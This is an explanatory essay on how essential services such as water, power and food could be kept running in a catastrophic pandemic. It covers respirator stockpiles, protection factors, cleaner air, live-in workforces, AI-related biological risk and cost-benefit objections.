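A more serious problem is that a medieval economy could shrink in proportion to its population. If 40% of a farming village died, the survivors could still work about 60% of the land, with about 60% as many people to feed. Most people in medieval England lived by farming, so almost any survivor could do the essential work. In the United States, under 2% of workers are farmers, and the food they produce reaches cities only with fuel, electricity, lorries, refrigeration and working payment systems.

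Reliance on specialists creates thresholds like the one in the village. Suppose a power station needs at least 6 of its 10 qualified operators. If each has a 10% chance of being absent, the station is short of operators about 0.2% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, this rises to 37%. For ten such services that all depend on each other, the same increase in absence cuts the chance that every one has enough staff from 98% to about 1%. The calculation treats absences as independent and leaves out substitutes, so it overstates the danger for services that could call on retired staff or extend shifts. It may understate the danger where operators share a control room and infect each other.

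Modern societies also have large advantages. They know what causes infection, can make respirators and vaccines, and can warn a whole country in minutes. During the 2020 lockdowns, many people stopped work or worked from home for months while food and power supplies continued. A society where most jobs can wait has more people who could fill essential jobs than a village where everyone farms, provided they can learn those jobs in time.

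No past epidemic has tested these advantages and weaknesses together. The Black Death killed enough people to do so, but the societies it struck had no power grids. COVID-19 did strike modern societies, but most of their workers survived. The Black Death shows that government and farming can survive very high mortality, but not whether a city would still have water after losing a third of the people who run its pumps.

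## Keeping essential services running in an extreme pandemic

A city could lose its water supply in a pandemic even if most of its pump operators survived, because frightened operators might stay at home. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) argues that modern societies could collapse in this way. Its main concern is vital workers, the minimum workforce needed on site to keep food, water, power, care and order going.

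One scenario is a "Wildfire" pandemic, in which an obviously deadly disease spreads so fast that vital workers die or refuse to go to work. Another is a "Stealth" pandemic, in which an infection with mild symptoms or none reaches most of humanity, and the serious harm appears only years later.

### How a Wildfire pandemic could stop services

The Wildfire argument starts from a disease that spreads too fast for a vaccine to arrive in time. The Omicron variant of COVID-19, for example, infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days after scientists sequenced its genome. Until a vaccine arrived, most people would have to stay at home, which they can do only while somebody delivers food and keeps the water and power on. If too many vital workers die or stay away, some households run out of food or water and go out to find more. That spreads the disease further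 and keeps more workers at home.

Gopal and colleagues define a Wildfire disease as one with an R above 5.5 before anyone takes precautions that kills more than 20% of known patients. At an R of 5.5, measures have to stop 82% of transmission to keep the epidemic from growing. Studies they cite found that typical COVID-19 measures stopped 62 to 77%, which would leave R between 1.3 and 2.1. The epidemic would still grow, but stopping just over half of the remaining transmission would make it shrink. People would also probably be more careful with a disease that killed one patient in five. The threat therefore looks more manageable than the argument suggests, although the disease could spread much faster than the average R in places such as meat plants and control rooms.

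The 20% threshold is a guess. SARS killed about 10% of patients in 2002 and 2003, and most health workers kept working, so Gopal and colleagues doubled that fatality rate. They say they don't know how deadly a disease must be to keep enough workers at home.

They put the yearly chance of a natural Wildfire pandemic at between almost zero and 0.1%. Smallpox is the only clear candidate in 4,000 years, and they allow for climate change making new outbreaks up to four times as common. Their estimates for accidents and attacks range from under 1% to 22% a year, but apply only if a weapons programme already has such a disease or if instructions for making one are public. They don't estimate how likely either condition is, so their figures can't be combined into an overall risk.

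### Whether frightened people go to work

Surveys give almost no guidance on how many people would turn up for work. In *Healthcare workers' willingness to work during an influenza pandemic*, Aoyagi, Beck and colleagues (2015) found 43 studies, in which the share of health workers willing to work ranged from 23% to 96%. The results varied so much that they gave up on calculating an average. Most respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and nobody knows how well their answers predict what they would do.

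*Willingness to work during initial lockdown due to COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of doctors in Bangladesh. Among the 40 who explained why they were unwilling to work or unsure, 30% mentioned the risk to their families and 25% a lack of safety measures. The sample is small, but both reasons suggest that better protection would persuade some of them to work.

In real outbreaks, staff have been more likely to keep working than the lowest survey results suggested. During SARS, some families threatened to disown relatives who went on nursing, but most of the nurses continued. The number of qualified staff at Sierra Leone's clinics held steady during Ebola, even though the disease was far deadlier than the Wildfire threshold. However, health workers have professional duties and training in infection control, and warehouse workers may not feel the same obligation to come in.

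Farming in Liberia provides some evidence about other workers. Rice yields fell by 12% nationally during the Ebola epidemic and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts, according to UN Food and Agriculture Organization figures cited in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025). Only about 1 in 400 Liberians caught Ebola, so illness explains very little of the loss. Mulhall and colleagues attribute most of it to fear, but quarantines and limits on gatherings also kept groups of labourers out of the fields, so the 12% fall doesn't measure the effect of fear alone.

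Liberia still harvested most of its rice crop. Services that rely on a few specialists are more fragile, since one infection in an electricity control room can put a whole shift into quarantine. In the United States, a third of water utilities had staff shortages during COVID-19, and meat processing fell by 40% at its lowest point.

The evidence suggests that many people would keep working through a very deadly pandemic if they had good protection and could avoid infecting their families. The evidence is much weaker on whether enough of them would work without protection. Gopal and colleagues also say little about how governments might respond, for instance by raising pay sharply or retraining people whose jobs had stopped.

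### Counting respirators

Protection for these workers would have to include respirators. Gopal and colleagues propose giving respirators first to workers who provide food, water, power and law enforcement and those who make more protective equipment, then to people who make spare parts and carry out repairs. They would put health workers last if supplies are short, reasoning that most people can survive for a while without hospitals but not without water.

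A health ministry might find that order hard to accept. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that it could also backfire, because lorry drivers may refuse to work if no hospital would treat them.

Mulhall and colleagues assessed whether the United States has enough respirators for the first three months of an extreme pandemic. They counted only types that protect better than disposable masks: reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters (elastomeric respirators), military gas masks, and powered respirators that blow filtered air into a hood or mask.

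| Quantity | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Vital workers | 27 million | 14 to 48 million |
| Respirators they need | 33 million | 16 to 65 million |
| Respirators in national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86 to 2.7 million |
| The same, plus workplaces, manufacturers and shops | 7.1 million | 4.2 to 12 million |

The ranges come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks plausible values at random for each uncertain input. Each range contains 90% of the resulting totals. The number of respirators needed depends on three uncertain inputs: how many workers are vital, what share of them need more than a disposable mask (70 to 100%), and how many respirators each of those workers uses (one to two).

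The number of vital workers is the largest uncertainty. During COVID-19, US authorities classed about 55 million workers as essential, and Mulhall and colleagues assume that 25 to 82% of them are vital. At the low end, restaurants and shops close, food goes straight to people's homes, and only a fifth of health workers come in. At the high end, all farm and health workers come in. Much of the range therefore reflects a decision about what to keep open, which a government could make in advance.

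The supply figures are rough too. The estimate that about 4.8 million of the respirators are in private workplaces is extrapolated from a survey of employers, assuming one to four respirators per user. The estimate for military masks ranges from 150,000 to 1.7 million because nobody outside the armed forces knows how many are still usable.

The shortage is still fairly certain, because even the high estimate of supply, 12 million, is below the low estimate of need, 16 million. The US government also bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, which the supply estimate doesn't seem to include. Adding them would bring the central estimate of supply to just under 10 million, less than a third of the central estimate of need.

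Workers who make and deliver protective equipment would need about 270,000 respirators to keep working, and national stockpiles hold about 440,000. If these workers received respirators first, the country could make more for everyone else. Officials would need to identify them before the pandemic, and the respirators might have to come from stock that hospitals were expecting.

Disposable masks would soon run out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* calculates that the 540 million in the national stockpile in 2022 would last about 50 million essential workers roughly 10 days at one a day. The Center for Health Security recommended a national stock of reusable respirators large enough for essential workers (2024), and later argued for buying them from American manufacturers because the shortages of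 2020 could recur (2025).

Hornbeck (2026) reports in *UK Health Security Agency to expand PPE stockpile* that Britain also plans to maintain its stockpiles of protective equipment. But the three months' supply Hallett recommended is for health and social care, and doesn't extend to power stations or food warehouses.

### How much a respirator protects

A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside, so a respirator with a factor of 100 lets in a hundredth of the particles. The table shows the factors measured in tests on people wearing the equipment properly, alongside the factors that US workplace rules allow employers to assume.

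| Type | Factor in tests | Factor under US workplace rules | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | under 10 | none | $0.10 |
| Disposable N95 respirator | 10 to 100 | 10 | $1 |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 100 to over 1,000 | 10 | $20 to $80 |
| Powered respirator with a loose hood | 10,000 or more | 25, or 1,000 for proven models | $600 to $2,500 |

Experts disagree about how much protection elastomeric half-masks would give. Gopal and colleagues think most users would not get even tenfold protection, because a tight mask needs an individual fit test and testing millions of workers isn't feasible. Others expect more than hundredfold protection. The two sides are partly describing different situations. A fit test takes a few minutes and is done by someone paying attention, whereas at work masks slip, stubble breaks the seal and people pull their masks down to talk. Planners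 should probably count on only about tenfold protection for untrained users.

Short breaks in wearing a respirator matter more than the quality of its filter. Suppose a worker wears a respirator with a protection factor of 100 for 95% of a shift and takes it off for the other 5% in the same air. The worker breathes in about 6% of the particles they would without a respirator (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05), so the actual protection factor is about 17. A perfect respirator would raise it only to 20.

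Protection therefore depends partly on comfort. More than 90% of people who wear tight masks for long periods get headaches or skin problems, according to Gopal and colleagues. Blueprint Biosecurity's *Towards a Theory of Pandemic-Proof PPE* (2024), written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, found that design flaws often reduced users' protection and made their work harder. Gopal and colleagues would prefer a powered device that needs no fit test, leaves the whole face visible and costs about $200 a year, but manufacturers have yet to sell such a device at that price.

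### Combining respirators with cleaner air

Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light all reduce the amount of live virus in a room. If they work independently of the respirator, the two factors multiply:

total reduction = reduction from cleaner air × protection factor of the respirator

Suppose a control room replaces its air twice an hour, and new filters and ultraviolet lamps raise that to the equivalent of 12 times an hour. The air then holds about a sixth as much virus. If the operators also wear respirators that cut the virus they inhale by a factor of 10, they breathe in about a sixtieth as much as before.

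Suppose an unprotected operator has a 50% chance of infection per shift. This is an extreme case, equivalent to sharing the room with an infectious person every day. In the standard model, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−dose), so 50% corresponds to a dose of 0.69. Dividing that dose by 60 lowers the risk to 1.1% per shift.

| Protection | Dose reduced by | Risk per shift | Risk over 60 shifts |
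|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | almost 100% |
| Cleaner air | 6 | 11% | 99.9% |
| Respirator with a factor of 10 | 10 | 7% | 98% |
| Both | 60 | 1.1% | 50% |
| Cleaner air and a respirator with a factor of 100 | 600 | 0.1% | 7% |

Either measure alone would leave almost everyone infected within three months. Together they would protect half the operators for that long, and a better-fitting respirator would protect nearly all of them. The real risk should be lower, because few operators would meet an infectious colleague on every shift. But cleaning a room's air does little to protect two people talking face to face, and the calculation excludes infections caught at home.

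The evidence for cleaner air is stronger in laboratories than in daily life. Gopal and colleagues report that 222-nanometre ultraviolet light, at levels within North American workplace safety guidelines, can inactivate 90% of airborne viruses within a minute. That is equivalent to about 138 air changes an hour. In the 1940s, ultraviolet lamps high on classroom walls seem to have reduced some infections, but they worked much less well where the children also travelled together on buses without lamps.

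Shoubridge and colleagues reported less impressive results in 2025 from a trial of germicidal lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The main analysis found no clear reduction in respiratory infections, and a secondary one found about 12% fewer a week. Residents could still infect each other elsewhere, such as in bedrooms. In the same year, Baduashvili and colleagues reviewed nearly 700 studies of air-cleaning technologies and found that only a small minority measured infections in people.

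Mulhall and colleagues think workplaces in an extreme pandemic would need at least ten times as much clean air per person as current good practice, which was designed with COVID-19 in mind. Few buildings could reach that with their existing ventilation. They suggest emergency measures such as moving fans from other buildings and making filter units from box fans, but say researchers still need to find out how much these would reduce transmission.

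### Living at work

Vital workers can also avoid infection by moving into their workplaces. In 2020, more than 40 employees lived for 28 days in the Pennsylvania factory where they made plastic for masks and gowns. Operators of water plants and electricity grids also lived on site, and some companies kept a second team in quarantine at home, ready to take over.

A live-in team is protected only if every member arrives uninfected. If each of 40 workers has a 1% chance of being infected on arrival, there is a 33% chance that at least one brings the virus in (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If quarantine and testing reduce each worker's chance to 0.1%, this falls to 4%.

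These cases show that motivated teams can live on site for a month. It is unclear whether this prevented infections, because nobody knows how many workers would have caught the virus at home. Badly run housing can increase the risk of infection. During COVID-19, migrant farm workers in crowded employer accommodation had more infections and more preventable deaths. Mulhall and colleagues therefore want high standards, generous pay and legal protection against exploitation.

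Live-ins suit a control room with 40 operators better than a food industry with millions of workers, many of whom have children. For larger workforces, separate shifts that never meet are more practical. It also helps to share absent colleagues' tasks among the remaining staff instead of hiring replacements, because every new recruit may bring in the virus. Mulhall and colleagues cite an estimate that this can double the labour available at the peak of an epidemic.

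The last layer of defence is a plan for when essential services fail anyway. Officials could map wells and rivers, choose ways to treat the water, and decide in advance who gets the remaining fuel. Neighbouring regions would probably be too busy with their own emergencies to help.

### Stealth pandemics and the "four pillars"

No known natural disease combines the features of a Stealth pandemic. Untreated HIV usually kills, but only years after infection, and it spreads slowly. Tuberculosis can lie dormant for decades, but it kills only a small share of the people who carry it. The scenario therefore depends almost entirely on somebody designing such a disease, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

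The first defence against an infection that makes nobody ill is to detect it, which would probably take routine sequencing of sewage or swabs. Officials would then have to persuade the public to accept burdensome precautions, possibly for years, while hospitals were no busier than usual. Gopal and colleagues want governments to recruit in advance respected scientists and doctors who could examine infected people and explain the danger. That would help, but many people doubted COVID-19 even when hospitals were full. Cleaner air has the advantage of also protecting people who don't believe the warning.

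A slow disease would at least give researchers time to look for a treatment. Gopal and colleagues cite HIV drugs as an example, but those took about 15 years to arrive, so early detection would still be essential.

A more recent proposal combines the defences against both scenarios into "four pillars": protective equipment, buildings that keep germs out, early detection, and medical countermeasures. Any pandemic germ must enter the body and spread, so the first three should work even against diseases that nobody has foreseen. The proposal's supporters think these three could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for under $1 billion, including 30 million elastomeric respirators for American workers for less than $500 million.

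That budget is optimistic because it allows less than $17 per respirator, while most now cost $20 to $80 before storage and delivery. The target of getting a respirator to each worker within 24 hours would be even harder to meet, given that Britain had trouble distributing equipment from one warehouse in 2020. Using protection that doesn't depend on identifying the germ is still a sound idea, even if the price and date are unrealistic.

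### AI and biological risk

AI is one reason people worry more about deliberate pandemics than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that leading AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to models because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop such weapons. It remains uncertain how much AI raises the real risk, since an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

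*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that experts also attempted. The tasks were done on computers, so they didn't test laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial designed to test that skill with beginners in a real laboratory. Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so the results may understate what current models can do.

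Safeguards in AI models can fail, so Bengio and colleagues also discuss the resilience of society. They sort measures by function and give examples for biological attacks:

| Function | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | make a shock less likely or less severe | screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Absorb | keep critical functions going during it | contact tracing, quarantine and early detection |
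| Recover | restore normal functions | stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics |
| Adapt | reduce vulnerability to the next shock | stronger international rules on biosecurity |

This scheme includes prevention, unlike the absorptive, adaptive and transformative capacities described by Blanchet and colleagues. The examples leave out protection for vital workers, which would fit well under "absorb". Bengio and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well any of these measures work against risks from AI.

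*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing countries' exposure to such risks by their vulnerability, their ability to cope with a shock, and their ability to adapt over the longer term. Many of the biological indicators in its trial run for Australia came from the GHS Index. Australia scored 82.2 for surveillance and reporting but 61.1 for its health supply chain, and according to the index, it had no requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale.

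Gandhi and colleagues call the exercise preliminary and didn't calculate an overall score because they had no standard for what counts as resilient enough. Using GHS Index scores also means the exercise shares the index's weaknesses, including the difficulty of separating preparedness from wealth. The individual gaps are more useful than a total would be. For example, an AI company deciding how strict its safeguards should be could learn more from the missing DNA screening than from Australia's fifth-place ranking for its health system.

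### The case against special preparations

A stockpile of respirators could be worth buying even if a Wildfire pandemic is quite unlikely. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, or $200 million a year if they last ten years in storage. With a 0.1% yearly chance of a Wildfire pandemic, and the $1.3 million per death that Glennerster and colleagues use, the stockpile would justify its cost if it prevented about 150,000 deaths when the pandemic came. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100,000, it would have to prevent about 15 million. A disease that infected half of all Americans and killed a fifth of those infected would kill about 34 million, more than twice that number.

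Competing health needs are a stronger objection. Charity evaluators estimate that malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000, so $2 billion might save 400,000 people if nets remained as cost-effective at that scale. If the stockpile had a 1% chance of being used in ten years, it would have to save 40 million lives when used to match this on average. However, few governments choose between respirators and nets, and the money would more likely come from defence or disaster budgets. Reusable respirators are also useful in ordinary years, for example in hospitals and during forest fires.

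Much of this protection is also unproven in the workplaces that would need it most. A mask that works for a nurse may be unbearable for someone lifting boxes in a hot warehouse, and may make it hard to hear instructions in a noisy plant. Before buying 40 million respirators, governments should test them cheaply by asking a few food plants and control rooms to work in them for a month in winter, then counting the infections, the mistakes and the times people took them off.

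The last objection is that describing catastrophic pandemics may give someone the idea of causing one. Gopal and colleagues warn that publishing details of dangerous viruses makes the viruses accessible to more people, but their article also describes what a very harmful disease would be like. The scenarios had already appeared in fiction and games, so a general description probably adds little risk, though this wouldn't be true of detailed designs. Planners don't need those designs, since a water company can prepare for a disease that spreads through the air and kills a fifth of its patients without knowing how to make it.
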